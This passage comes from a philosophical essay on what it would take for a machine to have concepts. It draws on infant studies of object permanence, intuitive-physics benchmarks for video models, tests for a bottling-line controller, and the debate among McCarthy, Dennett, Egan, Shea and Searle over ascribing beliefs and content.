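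Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, challenged this interpretation. They varied which event infants became used to before the test, and concluded that preferences for novel and familiar sights explained the looking times. A simple preference for the familiar full swing is less likely to explain the 1985 results, because that swing was just as familiar to the control group. But control infants who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, so familiarity probably had some effect.

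If the original interpretation is right, the full swing surprised the infants because they combined the information that the box was still there with the expectation that solid things do not pass through each other. That takes more than keeping a trace of the box, and it is a small step towards the recombination that many theorists require of concepts.

Xu and Carey tested whether older infants could work out how many objects were behind a screen. In one experiment, identical toys came out from behind two screens with a gap between them that nothing crossed. When the experimenters removed the screens, ten-month-olds looked longer at one toy (9.3 seconds on average) than at two (7.5 seconds), as though they had worked out that a single toy could not have moved from one screen to the other without crossing the gap.

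In another experiment, a toy duck came out from one side of a single wide screen and went back behind it, then a ball came out from the other side. Adults conclude that there are two toys. Infants who had not seen the toys emerge looked longer at two toys than at one (11.7 seconds versus 8.3). Infants who had seen them emerge one at a time showed much the same preference (10.3 seconds versus 7.3), so a lone toy apparently did not surprise them. The pattern changed when other infants first saw both toys together for a few seconds. By 12 months, infants succeeded without first seeing the toys together.

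A follow-up, *Infants’ ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, found the same difference between age groups using a cup sitting on a shoe. Ten-month-olds treated the pair as two things only if they had seen the cup move separately, but 12-month-olds could rely on knowing what cups and shoes are.

Xu and Carey infer that infants have the concept of an object before they have concepts like duck or ball. Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, had already used evidence of this kind against Quine and Piaget, whom she reads as denying that babies have the logical resources for any sortal concept. The results suggest testing separately whether a machine can track a thing by its path and whether it knows which changes a thing of that kind can undergo.

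### Surprise in video models

Researchers have adapted the infants' test for networks that learn from video. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied it to V-JEPA, a network from Meta. V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns video into lists of numbers, and a predictor, which estimates the lists for parts of the video that are hidden from it. The researchers let the predictor continue from the opening frames of a video and compared its estimate with the encoder's lists for the frames that actually followed:

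surprise = ‖predicted lists − actual lists‖

A larger distance counts as greater surprise. Each test item was a pair of videos that matched except that one showed an impossible event, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. The model was scored as correct if its surprise was greater for the impossible video, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

V-JEPA was right on 98 per cent of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and on 66 and 62 per cent in two other sets. On a further group of IntPhys videos, it did at least as well as people on every property tested. But a smaller version was not clearly better than untrained networks at detecting when one solid object passed through another, which five-month-olds had to do in the drawbridge experiment.

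The good result did not carry over to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses a new set of videos with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. People judged about 96 per cent of the main videos correctly. The V-JEPA model that had scored 98 per cent on the old set scored about 54 per cent, and its successor, V-JEPA 2, about 58. The best chatbot that accepts video, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about 56. The models' scores are generous because the paper reports each model's best result over many runs. The chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to newer ones.

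*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) later used a more direct method on the same videos. It trained probes, small classifiers that read a feature from a network's activations, on three video generators and several encoders. The probes distinguished possible from impossible videos only about 55 to 68 per cent of the time.

A high score may also be misleading. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the place and time at which each impossible event became visible, and checked whether the prediction error was higher there. They trained a V-JEPA model on recordings from cameras that young children wore on their heads. At an early stage of its training, they compared its results for 150 pairs of videos:

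| | Right at the place of the event | Wrong at the place of the event |
|---|---|---|
| **Right over the whole video** | 47 | 19 |
| **Wrong over the whole video** | 24 | 60 |

In 19 cases, the model got the right answer because of differences elsewhere in the picture, and in 24, averaging over the whole picture hid a correct response. The two measures agreed more often by the end of training, on about 89 per cent of pairs, including those that both got wrong.

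In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2's predictions still include a moving ball after it is hidden. They compared the model's prediction for the hidden region with the encoder's lists for two versions of the scene, one with the ball still there and one without it. At the moment of hiding, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92 per cent of 60 scenes. About a quarter of a second later, it was closer to that version in none of them. This version of the model scores 84 per cent on the original IntPhys. The encoder's lists still contained the information that the predictor needed, so the model met the information condition, but its predictor failed the use condition.

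A weak trace of the ball did remain in the prediction. One version of the model also kept the ball for about a second when the researchers hid most of the rest of the scene, as happens in training. After Xie and Alanwar briefly trained the predictor on scenes of balls in boxes, its predictions always included the boxed ball, and its IntPhys score rose to 93 per cent. But training without boxes also raised the score, so the score is weak evidence about whether a model keeps hidden objects in its predictions.

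The result is easier to see with video generators, because they have to draw what comes out from behind the screen. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a task in which three coloured balls roll out of sight and must reappear in the same lanes with the same colours. One generator produced an ending that did not fit the balls' earlier paths. A model trained for object permanence did better on a different task, where it revealed a ball in the right place after the ball had been under a cup on a turning table.

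Psychologists usually know how to interpret an infant's failure on such a test. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, suggests that this may not be true for machines, because current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, a single test is an unreliable guide to a machine's other abilities, and it is better to use several tests that could fail for different reasons.

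### Bottles or slots?

The tracking machine keeps a record of each bottle for three belt steps after its camera loses sight of it. The record might be about the bottle or about the slot it stands in, a stretch of belt that moves along with it. The bottle and slot normally travel together, so we can't tell which from the ordinary running of the line. Changing a bit inside the machine doesn't help either, because the arm will strike the same slot and the same bottle on both readings. Nor does removing the bottle, which makes the record false on both readings.

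Swapping two bottles shows whether the machine's record tracks a bottle or a slot. Suppose a bad bottle is just ahead of a good one, and a worker swaps them. If the record tracked the bad bottle, it would move back one slot. Instead, the machine's bit stays where it was, and the arm knocks the good bottle into the bin.

This mistake isn't decisive on its own, because an inspector with her back turned would make it too, and she thinks of bottles as individual things. A fair test requires the exchange to happen where the machine could detect it. But even with a second camera pointed at this stretch of belt, the tracking machine could not use the images. Its only rule moves every bit one cell whenever the belt moves, so nothing it detected could make a single bit follow a single bottle. The best interpretation is that a bit describes whichever bottle occupies a slot. The bit is about bottles,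 since the register exists to remove bad ones, but it does not pick out one bottle and keep track of it.

Leslie and Kaldy (2001) describe a basic object as something whose identity comes from its single path through space and time. A controller that worked this way would open a file for each bottle and keep the file attached to that bottle as the cameras followed it. If someone swapped two identical bottles under a cover, the controller would attach each file to the wrong bottle, and so pass the swapping test. The tracking machine cannot make that mistake, because it does not represent which bottle is which.

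### Stages in order

The belt's layout alone can keep the stages in order, but a machine might also store the order as a chain, in which finishing each step triggers the next. Many psychologists in the early twentieth century thought that animals and people produced complex behaviour this way, as a string of reflexes.

In *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951), Karl Lashley argued that skilled action could not be explained as a chain in which the feeling of each movement triggers the next. A pianist's fingers may strike sixteen keys in a second, which is too fast for the feeling of one stroke to trigger another. Saying "right" and saying "tire" involve much the same movements in opposite orders, so a movement cannot determine what follows it. When someone says "our queer old dean" for "our dear old queen", a sound from a later word comes out too early, which suggests that the later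 words were already prepared.

Lashley's example of the two words rules out a chain in which each movement always has the same successor, but it does not rule out every simple mechanism. On the bottling line, MOVE comes after both FILL and CLOSE, and a different step follows it each time. A machine can handle this by numbering the steps and storing the number it has reached. It would then perform the steps in the right order but could not use that order for anything else, such as working out what should have happened before capping.

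A famous story about a wasp is supposed to show how to detect such a mechanism. A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside as if to check it, comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the version that Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter popularised, she did this forty times. The moral is meant to be that the wasp follows her routine mechanically, even though it looks thoughtful.

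In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879, and found that the evidence was never as clear as the story suggests. Fabre reported that wasps from another colony stopped repeating the inspection after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp, which on one day pulled her prey straight in on the fifth attempt. In 1985, Jane Brockmann reported a systematic study of 31 wasps in which she moved each wasp's prey up to 15 times. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

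Repeating the inspection may also be sensible. Some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, and prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can get stuck. Keijzer also describes Gerard Baerends's study of a related wasp that looks after several nests at once. She visits each nest without food. How much food she brings there later that day, and even the next day, depends on the state of the larva and the remaining caterpillars. Baerends established this by changing the contents of artificial nests. This is better evidence about how a wasp represents a process than the repeated inspections, because her behaviour depends on the stage each nest has reached.

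Moving the cricket is still a good kind of test because it undoes one step and leaves the rest in place. The equivalent for a machine is to stop the belt, interfere with the work, and restart the belt. A pause alone is too easy a test. The tracking machine passes it because its bits move only when the belt does, and the sensor machine passes it without any memory. A harder version is to cap a bottle by hand during the pause, or empty a full one. A controller that represents how far each bottle has got should skip the capping in the first case and repeat only the filling in the second.

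If the filler runs dry, the filling step is missing. A machine might detect this because an engineer gave it a rule against capping empty bottles. It would be better evidence of a concept if the machine detected any missing step, including one that had never failed before. The planning machine may detect a gap in a sequence of symbols, but it can't detect one on the belt.

Reordering tests whether the machine represents why the steps come in a certain order. Filling, closing and labelling can occur in six orders. A bottle must be open when it reaches the filler, so filling must come before closing, which leaves three orders: fill, close, label; fill, label, close; and label, fill, close. A machine that has only a numbered list of steps cannot tell these three from the others. The planning machine can, if its rules specify what each step requires. It passes the test for the steps its rules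 cover, even though it does not predict that the filler may splash the labels.

Recognising the same process in another factory is harder still. A second plant might fill glass jars on a turntable and close them with corks. Suppose that f matches each step in the first plant with a step in the second. The order is the same if

x comes before y exactly when f(x) comes before f(y).

The machine has to match steps by what they do to the product as well as by their order, since washing, drying and ironing a shirt have an order that matches filling, closing and labelling. The planning machine can work in the new plant once an engineer has told it which station is the FILLER and which is the CAPPER, but then the engineer, not the machine, has recognised the stations.

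### A line with a purpose

An assembly line is a process that someone has divided among stations to make a product. Each station does a part that would be pointless without the others. In a hospital kitchen, trays may pass along a counter while one cook adds soup, another adds bread and a third checks the diet card. This is an assembly line, though it looks nothing like a bottling plant. A museum display that carries bottles past idle mechanical arms looks like a bottling plant, but it isn't an assembly line because it produces nothing. A machine that has only learned what factories look like would probably get both cases wrong.

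Taking part in an assembly line does not require the concept of one. Leafcutter ants grow fungus on leaves. Large workers cut the leaves, and successively smaller ones shred and chew the pieces and add them to the fungus garden. Each ant can do its part by responding to the pieces that reach it. Similarly, a person could screw caps onto bottles all day without knowing where the bottles come from or where they go.

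The ant probably lacks a grasp of means and ends. Baillargeon and colleagues cite Piaget's finding that infants start to do one thing for the sake of another at about nine months, for example by pulling a cushion aside to reach a ball. On their account, much younger infants already know that hidden objects are still there. A machine could likewise keep track of every bottle on a line without representing what any station is for.

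Keijzer quotes two philosophers who used the wasp story to make this point. Ruth Millikan wrote that the wasp does not seem to understand the purpose of its activity well enough to know when it has achieved it. Peter Carruthers wrote that it has no beliefs about what each step contributes. The story is poor evidence for either claim, but both suggest tests for machines. If bottles arrive with their caps already on, a controller that represents what capping is for should not cap them again. If the capper breaks, it should look for another way to close the bottles. If a customer orders empty bottles for a shop window, it should leave out the filling and keep the labelling. It should manage these cases without a separate rule for each, since an engineer could write a rule for any case known in advance.

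The controller also has to represent other workers as contributing to the result. If it only runs a chain of reactions, the capper has nothing to do when the filler slows down. A controller that represents the filler's job could send some bottles to a spare filler or accept a person with a jug as a replacement. It doesn't need to represent what workers think or want, because a line staffed entirely by robots is still an assembly line.

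The purpose of the line as a whole is harder to grasp because it comes from the people who built it, and understanding it fully requires some idea of people's intentions. A simpler version of the concept may not require this. A thinker could notice that when closed bottles stop coming out, the line is repaired and adjusted until they come out again, and could treat closed bottles as what the line is for. I would count this as a basic concept of an assembly line, with a thin conception to go with it.

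None of these tests uses words. The infants and Baerends's wasps give some reason to think that creatures without language can represent lasting objects and the stage that a task has reached, though Davidson would still deny concepts to a machine without language. There is no comparable evidence about assembly lines. People usually learn about them from other people, and language lets them learn about lines they have never seen. Language is therefore very useful for acquiring the concept, but that doesn't make it part of having the concept. If a controller could design a line for a new product, divide the work among whatever stations were available, and treat the hospital kitchen as the same kind of arrangement, its lack of a word for assembly lines would be a weak reason to deny that it had the concept.

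An assembly line can have a purpose that doesn't involve sales or wages. A family that sets up a line in a barn to bottle its own cider, for example, has no customers and pays no wages. The concept of a business may involve sales and wages, which depend on agreements that people put into words, but the concept of an assembly line need not.

The table applies the tests to the four machines as they stand, without extra sensors or programs.

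| Concept | Test | Timed | Sensor | Tracking | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Keeps a record of a bottle out of view | No | No | Yes, for three belt steps | No |
| Object | Follows a bottle that changes slots in view | No | No | No | No |
| Object | Counts two touching bottles as two | No | No | No | No |
| Process | Continues correctly after the belt pauses | No, the timer runs on | Yes, without memory | Yes | Only if it stores the step reached |
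| Process | Skips a step that a worker has done by hand | No | No | No | No |
| Process | Notices a missing step | No | No | No | In a plan, but not on the belt |
| Process | Separates harmless from harmful changes of order | No | No | No | Yes, where its rules cover the steps |
| Process | Recognises the process in another factory | No | No | No | Only after an engineer matches the stations |
| Assembly line | Accepts a new station for an old job | No | No | No | Yes, once someone updates its record |
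| Assembly line | Finds another means when a station fails | No | No | No | No |
| Assembly line | Tells a working line from a lookalike | No | No | No | No |

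## Is ascribing a concept more than a useful description?

Suppose a controller passed every test for having the concept of an assembly line. An engineer who said it had the concept might be stating a fact about the controller, just as if she had said it weighed four kilograms, or she might be using shorthand for many facts about its circuits and movements. Philosophers and computer scientists have defended both views and several in between. They have mostly argued about beliefs and representations, and what holds for a belief does not always hold for a concept.

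### The thermostat's three beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought we could properly ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) calls such an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it.

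McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about other subjects or about its own beliefs. He admits that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs or goals to it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, even though they measure temperature by many different mechanisms.

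To compare possible ascriptions, he writes B(s, p) for the claim that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. Under a good choice of B, new beliefs come from observation or communication, or follow plausibly from old ones. The beliefs are reasonably consistent, and the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. If two choices account for the same behaviour and the same changes of state, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs, which means ascribing none to a stone.

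The tracking machine does well by these criteria. In state 0 1 0 it believes that the bottle at the camera is good, the next one along is bad, and the one after that is good. Each belief comes from the camera or follows from an earlier belief when the belt moves. Adding a belief that customers dislike cracked bottles would explain no further movement of the arm, so the economy criterion rules it out. The timed machine does worse because it has no input that could detect a bottle, though we could still say that it believes every two seconds that one has arrived.

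Ascribing beliefs is more useful for larger systems. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve had kept the downstairs controller from shutting off the hot water. McCarthy's clearer example is the programs that shared one large computer among many users. If such a system refuses to run someone's program, a technician might suppose it believes that the program has just run, or that the user has exhausted his quota. The technician can test these ideas while knowing little about the system's code. Even with the complete code, a simulation might be a billion times too slow to be useful.

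This is a good case for ascribing beliefs, but McCarthy does not extend it to concepts. He writes that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, but that we need not say it understands the concept of "too cold", because the internal structure of that sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. A concept is a reusable part of a thought, so ascribing one makes a claim about the thought's parts, which ascribing a belief need not do.

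The sentence "the bottle one step past the camera is bad" has a word for bottles, but nothing in the tracking machine stands for bottles in general. In most of the designs that assign the eight patterns at random, no single cell even corresponds to the place. The function B assigns the same beliefs to all these machines, so its success doesn't show whether any of them has a concept.

### Patterns that anyone could bet on

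Daniel Dennett also starts from prediction, and distinguishes three ways to predict a system's behavior. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the system will work as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. If someone throws a brick at a man's head, we can predict he will duck, although nobody could calculate this from the light reaching his eyes and the chemistry of his nerves.

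Critics took this to mean that beliefs are only useful fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replies that beliefs are as real as centres of gravity, which are also abstract and which we also accept because they help us predict things. He argues from a definition under which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, describing a picture of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black squares with a few stray dots, describing the squares and listing the exceptions takes far fewer.

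Suppose that on a very bad day half of the tracking machine's 1,000 bottles are defective, and the arm strikes exactly the defective ones apart from ten mistakes. Listing whether the arm struck each bottle takes 1,000 bits. An observer who already knows which bottles were defective needs only the rule "it strikes bad bottles" and the numbers of the ten exceptions, which take about 100 bits at ten bits each. The machine's apparent aim of getting rid of bad bottles is therefore a real pattern by Dennett's definition. An engineer can do better with the rule that the arm fires three steps after the camera reports a failure. This rule is no harder to use and has no exceptions, so the intentional stance adds nothing for her.

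Dennett's best example is a system whose behaviour would be impractical to predict from its basic rule. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is on or off. A square with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next moment, one with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square goes off. Small groups of squares called gliders travel across the grid. In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer out of such groups, using about 10¹³ squares, and program it to play chess. Predicting a move by applying the rule would mean updating trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of moments. An observer who knew that the machine was playing chess could instead work out White's best move and predict that White would make it, and would often be right.

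McCarthy had used the same game twelve years earlier. He claimed, without proof, that robots living in the grid would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another to compete or cooperate, even though each could know the physics of its world completely. If so, any thinker with limited time would need to ascribe beliefs, not just humans who don't fully know the physics of their world.

McCarthy and Dennett disagree about whether two different interpretations can be equally good. McCarthy compares choosing beliefs for a machine to solving a cipher, where two different solutions almost never both make sense unless the message is very short. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown, who attribute different beliefs to the same woman. Each predicts her behaviour well and treats the failures as noise, but their predictions fail on different occasions, and they might even disagree about whether she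 will kill herself. Dennett holds that both patterns can be real and that no deeper fact settles which beliefs she has. He says the same of a machine that two people interpret as running different programs. They agree about everything it will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors. The tracking machine is a mild example. A visitor who takes it to be rejecting bad bottles counts ten errors, and an engineer who takes it to be acting on the camera's classifications counts none.

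If interpretations are this unconstrained, they may be trivial. The philosopher John Searle objected in 1992 that by the usual definition of computation, even the wall behind him was running a word processor, since some pattern in its molecules must match the program's structure. Millhouse (2021) proposes to exclude such cases by requiring that a short program could translate a system's states into a pattern before the system counts as properly instantiating it. For the row of three cells, the translation program only copies the bits. For a scrambled code, it needs a table of eight entries. For the wall, it would have to contain practically the whole run of the word processor, so the wall would contribute nothing. On this criterion, whether an interpretation fits depends much more on the machine than on the interpreter.

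In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett uses a lift to illustrate what he calls competence without comprehension, which is doing a task well without understanding it. Human operators once ran lifts by following rules about floors, doors and overloading. Engineers later wrote those rules into an automatic controller. The controller has to distinguish one floor from another and a safe load from an unsafe one, and there are good reasons for everything it does, but only its designers need to know them. They may explain the reasons to other programmers in comments, but the compiled program that runs the lift doesn't contain those comments.

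The tracking machine likewise doesn't need to know why anyone would want to remove a cracked bottle. Dennett thinks, however, that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many competences working together, with no further ingredient. According to *How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of the book, he expected computers to grow more competent but doubted that they would soon comprehend, because they lacked autonomy and social practices. On his view of comprehension, a controller may have only some of the competences that make up the concept of a bottle, so there may be no sharp answer to whether it has the concept.

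Jerry Fodor thought that predictive success was not enough, and that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists as a pattern of symbols inside the head. Dennett answers that behaviour can be orderly without an inner copy of the order. A bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics although those principles are not represented anywhere in the bird. Neither account has to be true of every system. In the planning machine, an engineer can find the BOTTLE symbol and watch the machine reuse it, so Fodor's account is correct for that machine. Dennett's account is enough to explain the lift and the tracking machine.

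### Real states with a gloss

Frances Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) takes a third position, that the internal states are real but what they are about depends partly on the people who study them. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarizes the position in three claims. First, calling a state a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about. Second, a state does not have its content essentially, since the same kind of state might have had different content or none. Third, people always attribute content for some practical purpose. This account is deflationary about representation but does not deny that people have minds.

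On her account, a theory of the tracking machine begins with its vehicles, the charges in the three cells. It then gives the mathematical function that they compute. If r(t) is the camera's result at step t and y(t) is the movement of the arm, then

y(t) = r(t − 3).

The machine delays a sequence by three steps, and it would compute the same function in a mail sorter. Egan says that the inputs and outputs of such a system have mathematical content, though she sees little point in asking whether they really represent numbers. A theory of such a system also includes facts about its normal surroundings, which she calls the ecological component. Here, the camera usually flags defective bottles, a bottle takes three steps to reach the arm, and people do not usually move bottles on the belt. Together with the function, these facts explain why the machine succeeds.

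"The bottle one step past the camera is bad" comes last, as a gloss, which is an informal description that connects the mechanism to what we wanted to explain. It lets us sort the machine's runs into correct ones and mistakes. When a worker removes a bottle and the arm strikes at nothing, Egan can explain the stroke by saying that the camera registered a failure three steps earlier and that the worker broke the usual link between cell and bottle. We may add that the machine misrepresented the belt, but in her view this is a convenient description, not an additional cause. For other purposes, we might gloss the same bit as a record of the camera's result or as an order to fire.

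Michael Kirchhoff challenges even the mathematical layer. He argues that computational models are idealisations and cannot be literally true of the systems they describe. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he notes that his criticism applies to much more than her account. Egan maintains that some physical systems literally compute. A register that engineers built to delay a signal seems a safe example, whether or not brains do.

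Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that researchers cannot identify the vehicles without first assigning them content. A neuroscientist looks for a signal that varies with something in the experiment, such as a feature of an image, and provisionally treats the signal as representing it. She may later decide that the timing of the signals matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a population of cells rather than a single cell. Since she revises vehicle and content together, Mace and Roskies think that placing one inside the theory and the other outside is only a verbal manoeuvre. They suspect that Egan will have to become a realist about both or a pragmatist about both.

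In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the features a researcher correlates with the signal help to determine content but are not themselves content. She treats the correlations as part of the theory. A provisional content may guide the search, but that does not make it an essential property of what the search finds. She adds that theorists want their theories to hold in environments where a particular gloss would make no sense.

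An engineer with an unlabelled tracking machine whose code had been scrambled would be in the neuroscientist's position. She would have to compare patterns of charge with bottles on the belt to find out which differences in charge mattered. Once she had written down the eight states and the rule for moving among them, she could delete every mention of bottles, and the description would still be true if someone moved the circuit to a mail sorter. This supports Egan where a complete description is possible. Mace and Roskies allow that neuroscience might one day reach such a description, but they think an account of the science should cover how scientists get there, so part of the dispute is about what counts as a theory.

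*Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) disputes Egan's argument that because we can describe what a frog's cells detect as flies, food or small dark moving things, our interests decide among these descriptions. Even if we cannot say exactly what a state represents, or it could have represented something else, it does not follow that it represents nothing or that its content depends entirely on us. What an aneroid barometer measures depends on where it is installed, so it can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. We can add that many real properties are inessential. For example, a building can be a school even though it could have been a hospital.

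Egan can reasonably answer that she never made content depend entirely on us, since the causal facts rule out most candidate contents. Nobody could sensibly gloss the middle bit as "it is raining", for example. But the inference from "not essential" to "only a gloss" looks weak, and her third claim needs separate support.

Ascribing a belief can be compared to measuring a temperature, a comparison Orlandi discusses. Saying that a room is at 20°C doesn't mean that the room contains a number. Similarly, ascribing a belief with a sentence doesn't imply that the belief is made of words. This is close to what McCarthy says about the thermostat, and it is a useful warning against reading concepts into a machine from the words we use to describe it. But the comparison has limits. Orlandi points out that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary in a way that the choice between ascribing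 a belief and ascribing a hope is not. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) adds that 212°F and 100°C are the same temperature, whereas two contents that pick out the same internal state, such as "bad bottle" and "bad letter", may be about different things.

### What content adds to causes

Realists such as Nicholas Shea think that correct and incorrect content explain success and failure, and that a purely causal description misses something. In *Content is pragmatic* (2020), Egan replies that Shea arrives at definite contents only by letting in practical considerations, and that science can do without those contents anyway.

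Shea answers the first charge with the example of a rat in a maze. At place L, the rat sees food elsewhere, works out a route and sets off. A cell in its brain fires at L. The firing correlates with being at L, but also with a small black dot on the floor there and with the angles between the landmarks in view. The rat kept this way of finding food because setting off in that direction from L leads to food. The dot can enter this explanation only if we add that such dots make it likely that the rat is at L. Similarly, an object's volume may correlate with its mass, but its mass is what tips the scales. Shea therefore takes the content of the firing to be "at L", and says that the theorist's interests played no part in the choice.

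By the same test, if the factory kept the tracking machine because defective bottles stopped reaching customers, the bit is about a defective bottle rather than the camera's verdict.

Shea's reply to the second charge is that robust correlations may explain how a system reliably produces an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. The arm reliably removes bad bottles and wears out its hinge just as reliably, but the machine's purpose is only to remove bad bottles. We can't learn that purpose from a list of correlations between cells and bottles.

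Egan could naturally answer by adding the reasons why the factory kept the machine to the other facts about its surroundings. She could then explain which outcomes count as successes, again without mentioning content. She could also group the smeared lens, the removed bottle and the swapped bottles together as cases in which the usual match between cell and bottle broke down. For a machine this simple, it is hard to see what the word "misrepresentation" would add. In the rat, many internal states feed into one another, and each of the contents we give them has to fit the rest of the calculation. A realist therefore has more reason to say that contents explain the outcome, in this case why the calculation leads to food, than with the machine. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, also defends a role for content in explanation, and describes the gloss on Egan's view as a way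 of marketing one's research.

So the two sides can agree about every charge, correlation and movement, and even about the machine's history. Egan locates the disagreement in whether such objective facts fully determine content or whether the theorist's explanatory goals are also needed. Two factories could have identical tracking machines, one kept because it removes defective bottles and the other because an insurer gives a discount if the arm always follows the camera. For Shea, the bits in the two machines differ in content whatever anyone wants to explain, whereas for Egan the factories differ in their reasons, and a theorist may reflect that difference in the gloss or ignore it. No measurement of either machine would settle the matter, but evidence could bear on it indirectly. Egan's third claim would look less plausible if the causal facts singled out one content in case after case.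 Shea admits that they leave content somewhat indeterminate, for example between "fly" and "nutritious flying object".

### Meaning for the machine

Other philosophers would say that all this concerns what the bits mean to somebody else. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out answers that a native speaker could have written, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that whatever meaning a computer's symbols seem to have exists only in the minds of the people who program it and interpret its output.

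We could replace the tracking machine with a clerk in a windowless room. At each step he receives a card marked 0 or 1, adds it to one end of a row of three cards, and passes out the card at the other end. The arm would work perfectly even if the clerk had never heard of bottles. Many critics of Searle's Chinese room argument replied that the understanding might belong to the whole system and not to the man inside it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, but still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can say that this assumes what he has to prove, namely that any understanding produced in this way would have to be the man's own.

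Searle also attacked McCarthy's claim that a thermostat can have beliefs. The study of the mind, he wrote, starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that gives thermostats beliefs is no longer about the mind. This complaint is fair if ascribing a belief is meant to identify things that have minds, but McCarthy didn't intend that. He ascribes mental qualities one at a time and refuses to combine them into a single notion of mind.

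John Haugeland attributed the lack of understanding to indifference, writing in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith developed a related idea, distinguishing reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, from judgment. To judge that a bottle is cracked, a thinker has to treat the bottle as part of a world that exists independently of her and that she can be wrong about, and she has to care whether she is right. Smith thought that the AI systems of his day only reckoned, but he did not argue that machines could never judge.

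If the tracking machine had a second sensor that cleared false bits, it would correct its record against the world, which is part of what Smith asks for. But the outcome would not matter to the machine. It would run the same way if the factory threw away all the bottles, good and bad, at the end of the day. This seems to be a real difference between the machine and a conscientious inspector, but it is less clear that the difference concerns concepts. An inspector who no longer cares about her job can still tell that a bottle is cracked, so Smith must mean a deeper commitment than caring about the task, and that is difficult to test for.

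Dennett gives Searle the same answer he gave Fodor about the vending machine, that human meaning is derived too. In his thought experiment from the 1980s, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until then. To protect the capsule, you build it into a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots. You cannot foresee every situation, so you let the robot make its own plans. Its goals all derive from your wish to survive, but over the centuries they may drift away from yours. Dennett argues that if the robot's states have only derived meaning, then so do ours, since we too are machines that natural selection built to preserve our genes.

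This analogy has a gap. The robot's states could get their meaning from the sleeper's thoughts, but natural selection has no thoughts that could give ours meaning. If human thoughts mean anything, their meaning arose from a process that had none. Dennett can accept this and point out that meaning could then arise in a machine in the same way. His reply defeats the argument that being designed prevents a machine from having its own meaning, but it leaves open Searle's claim that meaning depends on particular causal powers of the brain, which Searle never identified.

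### What could change anyone's mind

Each position is open to some kinds of evidence and closed to others.

| Position | Could change its verdict on a machine | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| Ascription as economy | A shorter list of beliefs that accounts for the same behaviour | The discovery that the machine uses a different code |
| Intentional stance | Failed predictions, or a different history of design or selection | The lack of an inner symbol for each belief |
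| Content as a gloss | A new explanatory purpose, which may call for a new gloss | The success of explanations that mention content |
| Realism about content | New facts about why the machine's behaviour persisted | A change in what theorists want to explain |
| Searle's view | Evidence that the machine shares the brain's relevant causal powers | Any skill that comes from running a program |
| Haugeland's and Smith's view | Signs that it matters to the machine whether it is right | Accuracy alone |

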